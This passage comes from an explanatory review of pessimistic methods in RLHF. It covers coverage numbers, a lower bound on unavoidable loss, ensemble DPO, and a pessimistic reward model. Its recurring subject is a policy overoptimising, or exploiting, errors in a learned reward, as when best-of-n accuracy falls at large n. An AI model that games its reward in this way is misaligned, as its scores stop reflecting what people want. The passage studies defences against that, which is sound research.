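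A lower bound is useful only if it is not far too low for the best response, which depends on coverage. Suppose the training data includes a good response 10% of the time and another response once in 100,000. The coverage number of a policy that always gives the same response is one divided by that response's frequency, so it is 10 for the first and 100,000 for the second. A pessimistic method's guarantee depends only on the coverage number of the policy it is meant to match, which is 10 if that policy always gives the good response, whereas guarantees for ordinary methods depend on the largest coverage number among all the policies they might choose.

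Even pessimism cannot remove the need for coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any method, there is a problem in which a policy with coverage number C beats it by at least

¼ × √(C × average squared score error).

If C is 100 and the typical error is 0.1, that unavoidable loss is 0.25. Their method, which uses the quadratic penalty on probabilities, matches this limit up to a constant factor. Best-of-n cannot always do so, even with the best n. On grade-school math problems, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while accuracy under their method held steady. But the right strength for the penalty depends on C and the squared error, and a developer normally knows neither.

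Barla and colleagues obtain a guarantee without a separate reward model. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on human comparisons. They split the comparisons into disjoint sets and train a policy on each. After correcting for differences in scale, they weight each response by the lowest probability any policy gives it. Training on different data makes the policies' errors more independent than using different random seeds would, although annotators' shared biases remain in every set.

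The proof covers only finite lists of prompts and responses. For 100 prompts with 100 responses each, it would require 59 policies for 95% confidence. The experiments used two or three, which was enough to stop the decline seen with ordinary DPO after a few passes through the data. Adding more policies made two of the models worse, because each policy had less data to learn from. At their best points, the combined policies beat the starting model 76.1% of the time for Llama and 87.2% for Mistral, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the stronger of two rival pessimistic methods. Some of the data came from other companies' models, which violated the rival methods' assumptions but not those of Barla and colleagues.

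Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make the reward model itself pessimistic by fine-tuning it to give low scores to the responses that best-of-n selects, relative to a reference policy's responses, while still fitting the human comparisons. Their guarantee requires that the data cover the policy being matched and that the model can represent the true reward. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with the new reward model beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% with the original. A policy trained with PPO on the pessimistic reward also did well without a KL penalty, even though it moved far from the reference policy. Distance from the reference policy is therefore not always a good measure of how wrong the scores are, and a reward model that is pessimistic in the right places can let the policy move further.
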